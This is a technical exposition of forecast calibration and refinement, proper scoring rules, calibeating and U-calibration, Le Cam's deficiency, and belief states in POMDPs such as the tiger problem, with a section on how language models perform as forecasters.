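In QuantEcon's test for this, the average of max(p − t, 0) must be at least as large for A as for B at every threshold t. The user from the previous section declares a fault above probability t, with a loss of 1 − t for a missed fault and t for a false alarm. The average is the loss this user avoids, compared with calling every part sound.

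| Threshold t | One test | Two tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.300 | 0.348 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 0.8 | 0.000 | 0.048 |

The two columns agree at 0.5, so the second test did not improve guessing. Forecasts from two tests are never worse than forecasts from one at any threshold, so they are more refined.

A less refined forecaster may still add information. Suppose one forecaster has a test with accuracy 0.9 and another has an independent test with accuracy 0.8. The 0.9 forecaster is more refined, but if both tests are positive, the odds of a fault are 9 × 4 = 36 to 1, a probability of 0.973, which neither forecaster could reach alone. Averaging their forecasts would give only 0.85. DeGroot and Fienberg make the general points that a forecaster can be sufficient for another without being sufficient for the pair, and that the average of two calibrated forecasts need not be calibrated.

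### Splitting a score

The most common score for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average of the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Lower is better. On the occasions when the forecast is p and the event has frequency q, the average is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Averaging the score over the forecasts splits it into two terms. The average of (p − q)² is the calibration error, which is zero for a calibrated forecaster. The average of q(1 − q) is the refinement score, which depends only on how the forecaster sorts the occasions into groups and would not change if the forecaster assigned different probabilities to the same groups.

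The split works for every proper loss, meaning one for which the true probability is among the best reports. Write L(q, p) for the expected loss of reporting p when the event has frequency q. Then

L(q, p) = [L(q, p) − L(q, q)] + L(q, q)

The bracketed term is the calibration error, and the last term is the refinement score. L(q, q) is the minimum of a family of linear functions of q, so it is concave, and spreading the forecasts cannot raise its average. A more refined forecaster therefore has a refinement score at least as low as a less refined one's under every proper loss.

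*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) writes the refinement part of the Brier score as the uncertainty of the event minus the forecaster's resolution. Resolution is the variance of the forecasts after recalibration. In the example, the uncertainty is 0.25. The forecasts 0.8 and 0.2 have variance 0.09, so the refinement part is 0.160. With both tests, the variance is 0.132 and the refinement part falls to 0.118.

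Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that the refinement score is the smallest loss attainable by relabelling the forecasts. It therefore measures the forecast's value as a representation under that loss. The calibration error is the extra loss a user incurs by not relabelling.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Refinement score | Brier score | Wrong guesses at face value |
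|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| One test | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.20 |
| One test, reported as 1 or 0 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 | 0.20 |
| Two tests | 0 | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.20 |
| Two tests, reversed | 0.529 | 0.118 | 0.647 | 0.80 |

### A score as a mixture of threshold decisions

Squared loss combines the losses of users at every threshold, weighting each equally. Schervish showed in 1989 that every proper loss for a yes-or-no event combines these same threshold losses, and that proper losses differ only in the weights. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a short proof for smooth losses.

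Let ℓ₁(p) be the loss of reporting p when the event occurs and ℓ₀(p) the loss when it does not. If the true probability is t, the best report is t, so the derivative of the expected loss must vanish there:

t × ℓ₁′(t) + (1 − t) × ℓ₀′(t) = 0

The ratios ℓ₀′(t)/t and −ℓ₁′(t)/(1 − t) are therefore equal. Call their common value m(t). If a perfect forecast has zero loss, integrating gives

ℓ₁(p) = ∫ from p to 1 of (1 − t) m(t) dt

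ℓ₀(p) = ∫ from 0 to p of t m(t) dt

If the event occurs, a user who trusts the report p misses it when their threshold t is above p, and loses 1 − t. If the event does not occur, the same user raises a false alarm when t is below p, and loses t. The integrals add up these losses, weighting each threshold t by m(t). A loss is strictly proper when every interval of thresholds has positive weight.

Squared loss weights all thresholds equally, with m(t) = 2. Log loss has m(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)), which is about 25 times as large at 0.01 or 0.99 as at 0.5, so it gives extra weight to users who act on a slight suspicion and to those who act only when nearly certain. A wrong report harms only users whose thresholds lie between the reported probability and the true one. If a forecaster reports certainty when the probability is 0.8, a user with threshold 0.9 acts when they should not, but a user with threshold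 0.5 loses nothing.

The weights also explain why proper losses can disagree about two calibrated forecasters. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) compares one who forecasts 0.2 or 0.8 equally often with another who forecasts 0.5 60% of the time and otherwise forecasts 0 or 1 and is right. The second has the lower Brier loss, 0.150 against 0.160, but the first has a slightly lower loss under the spherical score, which is also strictly proper (0.1754 against 0.1757). The spherical score gives thresholds near 0.5 almost three times the weight of thresholds near 0 or 1, and the second forecaster does worst near 0.5. Neither forecaster is more refined than the other, so no score can rank them correctly for all users.

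### The reversed forecaster

Suppose a forecaster has both test results, computes the posterior correctly, and always reports 1 minus it. After two positives the report is 0.059, and after two negatives it is 0.941.

These reports are as informative as the honest ones. Subtracting each from 1 recovers the posterior, so each forecaster's reports can be converted into the other's, and both forecasts are sufficient. Both have a refinement score of 0.118. But a user who takes the reversed numbers at face value guesses wrong 80% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. With an abstention loss of 0.1, the same user loses 0.672 on average, compared with 0.072 with honest reports and 0.100 with no data.

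This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, which compares representations by what an agent can achieve using the best rule for each. Taking a number at face value is only one rule, and relabelling the representation can make that rule perform terribly without changing the information. Sufficiency depends only on which observations a representation keeps apart. Because calibration concerns the format, a calibrated forecaster can provide no information, as the one who always reports 0.5 does.

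A bad format can be easy or hard to repair. A user who knows about the reversal can undo it with one subtraction. A user who doesn't know can compare past reports with outcomes, and a short record is enough when there are only three possible reports. With the 1,024 different posteriors from the earlier ten-test example, a user who treats each report as an arbitrary label would need outcomes for every one of them.

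Standard repair methods may also fail here. Isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing relabelling, would replace all three reversed reports with 0.5, making the forecasts calibrated but worthless. Temperature scaling, which multiplies the log-probabilities by one non-negative number, could do no better. Both methods rely on the assumption that higher reports go with higher frequencies, which is usually sensible but false for this forecaster.

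### Forecasts for users whose losses are unknown

A forecaster who serves many users rarely knows their loss functions. Foster and Hart prove that, over any sequence of forecasts and outcomes, the calibration error under a user's own loss function equals that user's regret, which is how much more the user loses than under the best fixed rule for turning the forecasts into actions. If the forecaster is calibrated, then no user has regret of this kind.

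Near-calibration is also enough to keep regret small. For a user with threshold t and losses 1 − t and t, regret is at most the square root of the calibration error in the Brier score, so an error of 0.0004 means a regret of at most 0.02. Foster and Hart prove a similar bound for every bounded proper loss. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who randomises can become calibrated in the long run whatever the outcomes.

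The guarantee doesn't require the forecasts to be informative, and convergence is slow. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) cites a result that no procedure can keep the total calibration error over T forecasts below the order of T^0.528 in the worst case, whereas regret of order T^0.5 is typical for online learning.

Foster and Hart (2022) asked whether one can correct a forecaster's calibration without losing the forecaster's expertise, and called this calibeating. Their simplest method looks up the past occasions when the forecaster gave today's forecast and reports how often the event occurred. Applied to the reversed forecaster, the method soon reports about 0.94 whenever that forecaster reports 0.059, and the Brier score falls from 0.647 toward 0.118. With three distinct forecasts and 3,000 outcomes, its Brier score exceeds the refinement score by at most about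 0.008, whatever the sequence of outcomes.

The user needs feedback on outcomes, however, and success under the Brier score doesn't carry over to every loss. The forecaster in the earlier comparison who was often undecided calibeats the one who reports 0.2 or 0.8 under the Brier score but not under the spherical score. The look-up method works for all proper losses that change smoothly enough with the report, but it can fail when the user must guess the outcome. If the outcomes alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 and the original forecast never changes, the running frequency is one half before each 0 and below one half before each 1. A user who guesses 1 at exactly one half is then wrong every time, while any constant guess is wrong half the time. Foster and Hart handle all bounded proper losses with a randomised procedure that also keeps track of its own forecasts.

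*U-calibration.* Kleinberg and colleagues propose a weaker requirement, which compares the forecaster with one who always reports the event's overall frequency. They define U-calibration error as the forecaster's largest total regret against this benchmark under any bounded proper loss. A forecaster can have a good Brier score and still have a high U-calibration error. In their example, a forecaster reports only 0 or 1 and is right 80% of the time, just like the first test reported as a certainty. Its Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 of the benchmark, which always reports 0.5. Suppose a user can bet on the event, which gains 0.9 if it occurs and loses 0.1 if it does not, or take the opposite side of the same bet. Following the forecasts earns 0.3 per round on average, while following the benchmark earns 0.4. The forecasts earn less because the user bets against the event whenever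 the forecast is 0, although the event still has probability 0.2 and is worth betting on at these odds.

Their randomised algorithm keeps the expected U-calibration error to order √T, a slower growth rate than any procedure can guarantee for calibration error. For yes-or-no events, checking one simple loss per threshold gives the worst case to within a factor of 2, as Schervish's mixture would suggest. But the benchmark is weak, since a forecaster can meet it without telling users anything beyond the base rate. The problem is harder with more than two outcomes, because forecasts can be well calibrated for each outcome separately and still leave some user with high regret.

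*Decision calibration.* The data needed for full calibration grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. Zhao and colleagues proposed decision calibration in 2021 to avoid this. It requires that users who choose among a limited number of actions can trust the forecasts both to pick an action and to predict their loss. The data needed then grow only polynomially with the numbers of actions and outcomes. The guarantee does not cover users with more actions than the forecaster allowed for.

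Gopalan and colleagues introduced omnipredictors in 2021 for forecasts based on features of each case. As Kleinberg and colleagues describe them, an omnipredictor's output can be transformed to suit any loss in a chosen class of convex losses, and the result is nearly as good for that loss as the best rule in a reference class. One training run can thus serve users whose losses nobody specified in advance. The known construction relies on multicalibration, a stricter condition than overall calibration because it requires calibration within many overlapping groups at once. The guarantee is relative to the reference class, so if no rule in the class uses the second test, an omnipredictor might not use it either.

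### Refining before calibrating

Relabelling can remove calibration error but cannot restore lost refinement, so a developer might focus on reducing refinement error first. Berta and colleagues found that neural networks often reach their lowest calibration error and their lowest refinement error at different points in training. Developers usually stop training when the total loss on held-out data is lowest, which in those cases is a compromise that minimizes neither error.

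They instead stop training when the held-out loss after temperature scaling is lowest, then apply the scaling to the final network. In ten training runs for each of two image networks on three datasets, this stopping rule generally gave a lower test log loss than stopping on the total loss and then scaling. It also helped on most of the larger datasets in a collection of 196 tabular datasets, though results on small or easy ones were noisier.

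A simple model shows why refining a classifier first and calibrating it afterwards can work. If the two classes are equally common and have normal distributions with the same covariance, a linear classifier's refinement depends only on the direction of its weight vector, and the vector's length sets the classifier's confidence. The right rescaling of the vector therefore removes all calibration error without changing refinement. This exact guarantee is limited to such models. Elsewhere the method needs held-out data and a relabelling simple enough not to overfit them.

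### Language models as forecasters

Recent work on language models finds that calibration is easier to fix than discrimination, the ability to separate true cases from false ones. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Qwen3, without further training, had worse Brier scores than a constant forecast of 0.5, which scores 0.25. Their forecasts could still have been informative, since the reversed forecaster also scores worse than 0.25. Fitting a simple rescaling to the forecasts brought their calibration close to that of models trained on proper losses but could not improve discrimination. In the trained models, calibration carried over to new scientific domains but discrimination did not. A model's forecasts may therefore be well calibrated in an unfamiliar field and still provide little information.

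Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, tested models on 1,499 questions about real events. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 0.149 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179. About 29% of the events occurred, so a forecaster who gave that probability for every question would have scored 0.207.

Prediction markets still outperformed every model in a test that began in September 2026. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded search results for 150 prediction-market questions while the questions were open, and later gave every model the same results. Much of the gap between the models and the market came from the evidence the models were given. Where the gap was large, missing public information accounted for nearly three times as much of it as misreading did. Changing the search provider changed a model's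 Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the spread across models.

A language model can improve an established forecast even when its own forecasts are worse. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), the best language model scored 0.095 on 4,974 questions, worse than the 0.076 of a calibrated external forecast. A combination that varied the weight on each source according to its past competence scored 0.073. This was 3.35% better than the external forecast alone, so the external forecast was not sufficient for the pair.

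## Le Cam's deficiency and approximately sufficient representations

Forecasters usually round their probabilities. Rounding merges different posteriors, so a rounded posterior is generally not sufficient. Exact sufficiency is just as easily lost in many other models. For example, the number of positives from two tests is no longer sufficient if their accuracies differ even slightly, as with 0.80 and 0.81. De Heide showed that an agent may be unable to compress its data at all without losing value in some decision.

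The loss can still be tiny. If an agent kept only the number of positive results and that number is one, it can toss a coin to assign the positive to one of the two tests. For a faulty part, the two possible orders have true probabilities of 0.152 and 0.162, and the coin toss makes each 0.157. In 1964, the statistician Lucien Le Cam built a general measure of approximate sufficiency from discrepancies of this kind.

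### The least error of an imitation

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. For finitely many outcomes it is half the sum of the absolute differences, so the coin toss is off by ½ × (0.005 + 0.005) = 0.005 in each state.

Let an agent that holds T invent a record of the full data X with random noise M that does not depend on the state. The deficiency of T relative to X is the smallest error it can guarantee in the worst state:

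δ(T, X) = min over M of max over s of ½ Σ over x of |Σ over t of P(t | s) × M(t, x) − P(x | s)|

By Blackwell's theorem, δ(T, X) is zero exactly when T is sufficient. Akdemir (2025), in *Approximate Computation via Decision-Theoretic Simulability*, points out that the reverse deficiency, δ(X, T), is always zero because anyone with the data can compute T, so it doesn't measure what T preserves. The two are easy to confuse, and Akdemir (2025), in *Le Cam Distortion*, states the condition for sufficiency as δ(X, T) = 0, which every statistic meets.

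The Le Cam distance between two experiments is the larger of the two deficiencies. For a representation, it is just δ(T, X). For experiments that Blackwell's order cannot rank, both deficiencies are positive. Of the two channels discussed earlier, one erases a bit with probability 0.4 and the other flips it with probability 0.1. Replacing erasures with coin tosses brings the erasing channel within 0.10 of the flipping one. Discarding 40% of the flipping channel's bits at random brings it within 0.06 of the erasing one. No other added noise gets closer in either direction, so the Le Cam distance is 0.10.

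### The randomisation theorem

Deficiency is useful because it limits the damage in every decision at once. The randomisation theorem, which *Le cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* credits to Le Cam's 1964 paper, can be put as follows for finite experiments:

δ(T, X) ≤ ε if and only if, for every loss between 0 and 1 and every rule based on X, some rule based on T has an expected loss at most ε higher in every state

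One direction has a short proof. An agent with T can use the best noise to simulate a record from T, then apply the rule for X to that record. Two distributions' averages of any quantity between 0 and 1 differ by at most their total variation distance, so the expected loss rises by at most ε in each state.

The proof of the converse extends the game between a critic and an imitator from Börgers's proof of Blackwell's theorem. van Rooyen gives a version for a fixed prior, following the statistician Erik Torgersen. Here the critic chooses a prior, along with a loss between 0 and 1 for each pair of state and record, and the imitator chooses the noise M. The critic's payoff is the average loss of the invented record minus that of the true one. Reporting the record is itself a decision rule for X, so by assumption the imitator can answer any single choice by the critic with noise that keeps the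 payoff at or below ε. By the minimax theorem, some single M does so against every choice. The critic's best reply to that M is to put the whole prior on the worst state and assign a loss of 1 to each record that M produces more often than X does. The payoff is then the total variation distance in that state, so this distance is at most ε.

The game also shows that the deficiency equals the largest drop in value that T causes under any prior and any loss function with values between 0 and 1. The drop in any single such decision problem is therefore a lower bound on the deficiency.

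### Imitating two tests with one

Suppose an agent kept only the first of two tests that are each correct with probability 0.8, and it has to imitate the number of positives. After a positive result, let it report two positives with probability 0.68 and one otherwise. After a negative, let it report none with probability 0.68 and one otherwise. For a faulty part this gives:

| Positives | True probability | Invented probability |
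|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.64 | 0.8 × 0.68 = 0.544 |
| One | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| None | 0.04 | 0.2 × 0.68 = 0.136 |

The total variation distance is ½ × (0.096 + 0 + 0.096) = 0.096. By symmetry, the distance is the same for a sound part, so the deficiency is at most 0.096. With even priors, 0.68 is also the probability that the second test agrees with the first.

The following decision problem shows that no other noise does better. The agent can guess the state or abstain for a loss of 0.2. If it knows the number of positives, it guesses after two or none and abstains after one, so its expected loss is 0.02 + 0.32 × 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.104. If it knows only the first test result, its expected loss is 0.200 whether it guesses or abstains. The difference is 0.096, so by the theorem the deficiency is at least 0.096.

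At the earlier abstention loss of 0.1, the agent's shortfall from using the first test is only 0.028, the difference between 0.100 and 0.072. For an abstention loss c between 0.06 and 0.2, the shortfall is 0.68c − 0.04. It peaks at c = 0.2, and its value there, 0.096, is the deficiency. Above c = 0.2 the shortfall is 0.16 − 0.32c, which falls to zero at c = 0.5, where abstaining is no better than a blind guess.

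The imitation serves to prove the guarantee, but it can be a poor way to act. At c = 0.1, an agent that invents a count and follows it answers 68% of the time and is wrong 20% of the time when it answers, so its expected loss is 0.68 × 0.2 + 0.32 × 0.1 = 0.168. Always abstaining would lose only 0.100.

The bit "at least one positive" has a larger deficiency than the first test, 0.145, although it carries more mutual information with the state. When the bit is on, the best noise outputs two positives with probability 0.515 and one positive with probability 0.485. The decision problem that attains this deficiency is guessing whether a part is faulty when 3 parts in 11 are. The error rate is 0.127 with the number of positives and 0.273 with the bit.

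### Computing and bounding it

For finite tables, the deficiency can be computed with a linear programme. Akdemir writes it with three kinds of unknowns: the entries of M, a bound on the absolute error for each pair of state and record, and a number t. The programme minimises t, provided that each row of M is a probability distribution and that half the sum of the error bounds in each state is at most t. Using one test to imitate the number of positives takes 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 unknowns.

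van Rooyen gives a similar programme that averages the error over a prior, where Le Cam takes the worst state. (The printed objective leaves out the factor ½, so its result has to be halved.) With even priors, the averaged deficiency is 0.096 for the first test and 0.100 for the bit. The bit looks much worse in Le Cam's version because its weakness is concentrated in sound parts, and the averaged version takes only half of the error there into account.

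The tables grow quickly with the data, and explicit formulas are rare, so statisticians usually settle for upper bounds on the deficiency. Any particular choice of noise gives such a bound. For example, an agent might round a normal measurement, with unknown mean and variance 1, to three decimal places before storing it. The rounded value is not sufficient, but if the agent replaces it with a uniformly random number from the 0.001-wide interval of values that round to it, the new number's distribution is within about 0.0001 of the original measurement's, whatever the mean.

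With 10,000 such measurements, adding up the errors gives a useless bound of about 1. *Le cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* presents better tools, including the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. This distance is never smaller than the total variation distance, and its square grows at most in proportion to the number of independent observations. The squared distance is about 0.001²/48 for one rounded measurement and at most about 0.0002 for 10,000, so the deficiency is below 0.015.

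### A bound from missing information

When the agent has a settled prior, the bound of Györfi and colleagues from the discussion of fixed losses requires no search for the best noise. For any loss between 0 and 1, it reads

loss of value ≤ √(½ × I(S; X | T))

Here I(S; X | T) is the missing information, I(S; X) − I(S; T), in natural units, or nats.

In the proof, the agent again simulates a record. Given T = t, it draws X′ from the distribution of X given t and applies the best rule for the full data to X′. The true record X can still depend on the state S given t, but X′ is independent of it. The expected loss given t therefore rises by at most the total variation distance between the joint distribution of S and X given t and the product of their marginal distributions given t. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most the square root of half the relative entropy between the two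 distributions. That relative entropy is the mutual information of S and X given T = t. The average of the square roots over t is at most the square root of the average, which gives the bound. *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures* extends the bound to representations that add noise to the data.

| With even priors | First test alone | At least one positive |
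|---|---|---|
| Missing information (nats) | 0.126 | 0.089 |
| Bound on the loss of value | 0.251 | 0.211 |
| Largest actual loss of value | 0.096 | 0.100 |
| Loss of value, abstaining for 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| Loss of value, guessing | 0 | 0 |

The bound is more than twice the largest actual loss in both columns, and the representation with the smaller bound has the larger maximum loss. But the bound can be nearly exact. If the data are one test that is right 51% of the time and the agent discards it, the missing information is 0.0002 nats, the bound is 0.01, and the error rate rises by 0.01, from 0.49 to 0.50.

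The square-root bound is loosest when the full data would allow almost no loss. *Rate-Distortion Analysis of Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2021) proves that, again for losses between 0 and 1, the best loss from T is at most twice the best loss from X plus three times the missing information. If the full data permit a perfect decision, 0.0002 missing nats can therefore raise the loss by at most 0.0006, instead of 0.01. Squared loss also allows a bound without the square root. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Minimax Excess Risk* (2022) has such a bound for learning algorithms. When the task is to report the probability of a fault, Pinsker's inequality directly limits the rise in squared loss to half the missing information. For the first test, this limit is 0.063 and the actual rise is 0.042.

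### Where the guarantee demands too much or promises too little

A worst-case guarantee covers decisions that the agent may never face. In an example from Akdemir, the state is a pair of bits, the data reveal both, and the representation keeps only the first. Any attempt to reproduce the data from the representation must guess the second bit, so the deficiency is ½, even though an agent that needs only the first bit loses nothing.

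In very rich models, omitting a single observation can leave a large deficiency. Le Cam (1974), in *On the Information Contained in Additional Observations*, found cases where dropping one of m + 1 observations leaves a deficiency that does not shrink to zero as m grows. This can happen when the state is any pattern of red and blue on a line segment and each observation gives the position and colour of a random point. One more observation gives the colour of a new point, which the earlier ones may not help to predict, so the deficiency is ½ for every m. Someone who only wants to know how much of the segment is red would lose little without that point. Le Cam also studied a second measure, "insufficiency", and bounded it by √(2D(n − m)/n) for an agent that keeps m of n observations, where D is a coefficient for the dimension of the model. With D = 10, dropping one observation in 10,000 gives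 an insufficiency of at most 0.045.

A small deficiency can also allow a large loss, because the guarantee scales with the stakes. Suppose a warning sign appears with probability 0.001 if a machine is dangerous and never if it is safe. An agent that ignores the sign can imitate it by inventing one with probability 0.0005, so the deficiency is only 0.0005. If the two states are equally likely and a wrong verdict carries a loss of 1,000,000, ignoring the sign raises the expected loss by 500. Log loss has no upper limit, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it.

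Estimating a deficiency from samples is harder than computing one from known tables. If a state produces 1,024 records with equal probability and an analyst draws 1,024 samples, about 37% of the records never appear. The observed frequencies are then about 0.37 from the true distribution in total variation, which is larger than most deficiencies of interest. The analyst also needs enough samples from every state, including the rare ones. Verifying exact sufficiency from data means testing conditional independence, and Shah and Peters showed that with continuous data no such test is reliable without further assumptions. Linder, Györfi and Walk found that testing for classification error alone is easier. A more realistic aim than exact losslessness is a representation that loses at most δ under every loss in a given class, which Györfi and colleagues call universally δ-lossless.

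### Uses in representation learning

*Le Cam Distortion* applies deficiency to transfer learning, which means training a system on data from one source for use on data from another. A common method trains the representation until the two sources look alike. If the first source has sharp images and the second has blurred ones, this can destroy detail in the sharp images. Akdemir instead learns noise that turns sharp data into blurred data, and leaves the original representation intact. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy on the original images stayed at 81.2% with this method, while the image-translation method CycleGAN caused a drop of 34.7%.

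The experiment is better evidence for the method than for a guarantee. Its training objective was the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of selected functions under two distributions. Akdemir's other paper shows that rescaling those functions can make the discrepancy arbitrarily small, even for two distributions at total variation distance 1. A low discrepancy therefore does not bound the deficiency unless further assumptions connect the two.

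That paper also bounds the tradeoff between making sources look alike and retaining their information. The error in reconstructing the first source from its representation, plus the mismatch between the two representations in the worst state, is at least the deficiency of the second source relative to the first. For example, if the first source shows a bit exactly and the second flips it with probability 0.25, this deficiency is 0.25. If the representations add no noise, the reconstruction error is 0 and the mismatch is 0.25. If both representations flip their input with probability 0.25, the error is 0.25 and the mismatch is 0.125. The mismatch disappears only when both flip their input with probability 0.5, which leaves no information in either representation.

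Lin and Mei (2025), in *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics*, measure approximate sufficiency by lost information instead of a worst-state distance. They study SimCLR, which makes two randomly altered views of each image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and trains an encoder to recognise which views come from the same image. They treat one view as the data and the other as the state, and measure how much information about the second view the encoder discards from the first. They prove that minimising the SimCLR loss makes this amount small, given enough data and a flexible enough class of encoders.

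Their bound on the loss in a later task is a constant times the sum of the square root of the missing information and an error term that measures how much the random alterations disturb the task. The error term matters because the encoder only has to be nearly sufficient for what the two views share. If the alterations scramble colour, an encoder can discard colour and still be sufficient in this sense, but it would be little help in telling ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

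## What must be remembered to act over time

Blackwell's theorem and Le Cam's deficiency concern an agent that has finished observing. Most agents have to compress their data while still receiving more, and a summary that loses nothing for the present decision can make a later one worse.

An agent that remembers only whether at least one of two tests was positive loses no accuracy if it guesses immediately. If it sees a third test before guessing, its error rate is 0.152, instead of the 0.104 it could achieve by remembering the number of positives. The odds of a fault explain the difference.

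| First two results | Odds of a fault | After a third positive | After a third negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two positives | 16 | 64 | 4 |
| One positive | 1 | 4 | 1/4 |
| No positives | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/64 |

The agent should guess "faulty" when the odds exceed 1. After two positives, it should guess "faulty" whatever the third result is, while after a split it should follow the third result. The right guess therefore differs between these cases only if the third result is negative, but the bit doesn't distinguish them. An agent with the bit starts from odds of 0.96/0.36 = 2.67, and a negative result lowers them to 0.67, so it guesses "sound". Two positives followed by a negative have probability 0.64 × 0.2 = 0.128 if the part is faulty and 0.04 × 0.8 = 0.032 if it is sound. With even priors, guessing "sound" in this case adds ½ × (0.128 − 0.032) = 0.048 to the error rate, which is the whole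 difference.

Before the third test, the agent therefore needs to store a plan for each possible result, and the three rows of the table require three different plans. Over a longer sequence, the memory must support its own updates as well as the final decision. Suppose the agent will see eleven results and guess only at the end. After ten results it needs just three labels, because the last test cannot overturn a lead of two or more. But it needs more than three earlier, since after nine results it must still tell a lead of one from a lead of three. The number of labels needed peaks at seven, after the sixth test.

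### The belief state

The standard model of such problems is the partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it by sets of hidden states and actions and three functions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a moves the world from state s to state s′. O(s′, a, o) is the probability of then observing o. R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, so higher numbers are now better. The agent maximises its expected total reward, often with a discount factor γ below 1 that multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ^k.

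The belief state b is the posterior over the current hidden state given the whole history of actions and observations. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × [Σ over s of T(s, a, s′) × b(s)] / P(o | b, a)

The sum moves the old belief forward in time, and the other factors apply Bayes' rule. Suppose wear makes a sound part faulty with probability 0.1 between tests. From even odds, a positive result raises the probability of a fault to 0.8, wear raises it to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82, and a negative result lowers it to 0.53. If the negative result comes first, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.28 and 0.61. The order of the results now matters, so the count is no longer sufficient, but the agent can still update its belief without consulting the record of past results.

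Failing to observe something also changes the belief. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent in a corridor of four cells can see only whether it is at the goal, the third cell, and 10% of its moves go the wrong way. It is equally likely to start in any of the other three cells. If it moves east twice without seeing the goal, the probability that it is in the last cell rises from 0.333 to 0.736.

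Two works of 1965 developed the theory in which the belief state is enough for optimal control: Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, and Striebel (1965), in *Sufficient statistics in the optimum control of stochastic systems*. The proof works backwards from the last step. With one step left, action a has expected reward Σ b(s) × R(s, a), which depends on the history only through b. Now suppose that the best attainable value with k − 1 steps left is a function V of the belief. With k steps left, action a is worth

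Σ over s of b(s) × R(s, a) + γ × Σ over o of P(o | b, a) × V(b′)

The probability of each observation o depends only on the current belief b and the action a, and the update rule computes the next belief b′ from b, a and o. The formula uses nothing else from the history, so the best action and its value again depend only on the belief. By induction, this holds for any number of steps. With discounting, it also holds for problems that never end, because rewards in the distant future contribute almost nothing.

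Plans divide the space of beliefs much as single actions do for a one-off decision. The expected reward of a fixed plan is linear in the belief b, and the agent picks the plan with the highest expected reward. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* shows that, with finitely many steps, the best value is therefore a convex function of b made of finitely many linear pieces.

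### Information states

The proof uses only two properties of the belief state, and other summaries can share them. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, define an information state as a function Z of the history that meets two conditions for every history h, with summary z, and every action a:

- It predicts the reward: E[R | h, a] = E[R | z, a].
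- It predicts its own successor: the next value of Z has the same distribution given h and a as given z and a.

Replacing b with z in the induction shows that an agent can act optimally based on any information state. The definition of an information state doesn't mention hidden states.

An information state has to predict the reward and its own next value, but not everything the agent will observe. Suppose a robot works in a room with a television whose pictures have no effect on its task. A summary of the rest of the room is an information state, even though it can't predict the next picture. The full belief state would also track whatever determines the pictures. Symmetry can also reduce what the agent must remember. If a position and its mirror image have the same rewards and mirrored dynamics, then the distance from the centre is an information state, even though it doesn't record which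 side the agent is on.

In linear-quadratic control, a single estimate can replace the belief. Suppose each action shifts an object's position by a chosen amount plus normal noise, the agent sees the position with normal noise, and the loss is the square of the next position. If the estimated mean is m, the expected loss of a shift a is (m + a)² plus a variance that the action doesn't affect. The best shift is therefore −m, however uncertain the agent is. If both noise variances are 1, the variance of the estimate settles at 0.618, and each new reading moves the agent's predicted position 0.618 of the way toward the reading.

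This saving comes partly from how the belief is stored. The variance follows a schedule that the agent can compute in advance, so the mean and the time together determine the whole belief. If the sensor's quality varied unpredictably, the mean would still determine the best action, but the agent would also have to remember the variance for the next update. For example, a reading of 5 with noise variance 1 moves an estimate of 3 to 3.4 if the estimate's variance is 0.25, but to 4.6 if its variance is 4.

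### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues use a problem with two doors to illustrate how little memory an optimal agent may need. A tiger is behind one of the doors. The agent receives a reward of 10 for opening the other door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening, which identifies the tiger's side correctly with probability 0.85. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and the problem starts again.

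In the tiger problem, an agent with one step left should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is. With two steps left, it should listen whatever it believes, because opening a door would leave it with no information for the last step. What it should do after listening still depends on its current belief. Five plans can be best, and the best one changes when the probability that the tiger is behind a given door crosses 0.02, 0.39, 0.61 or 0.98. All five begin with listening, so an agent that remembered only its next action could not tell which plan to follow.

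When the problem continues indefinitely with discounting, the best rule from an even start is to listen until the agent has heard one side two more times than the other, which raises its belief in that side to 0.97. A controller can follow this rule with five memory states, three for listening (no lead, or a lead of one on either side) and two for opening a door. If we ignore discounting, the agent listens 2.7 times and gains about 4.0 per door opened, on average. An agent that acted only on the latest sound would be right at most 85% of the time and lose 6.5 on average whenever it opened a door, so it would do better to listen forever.

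If listening is only 65% reliable, the agent should wait for a lead of five, which requires eleven memory states. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the size of the best controller cannot be bounded in advance from the size of the problem. In some problems, no finite controller is optimal. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon* introduced finitely transient policies, which have a finite description.

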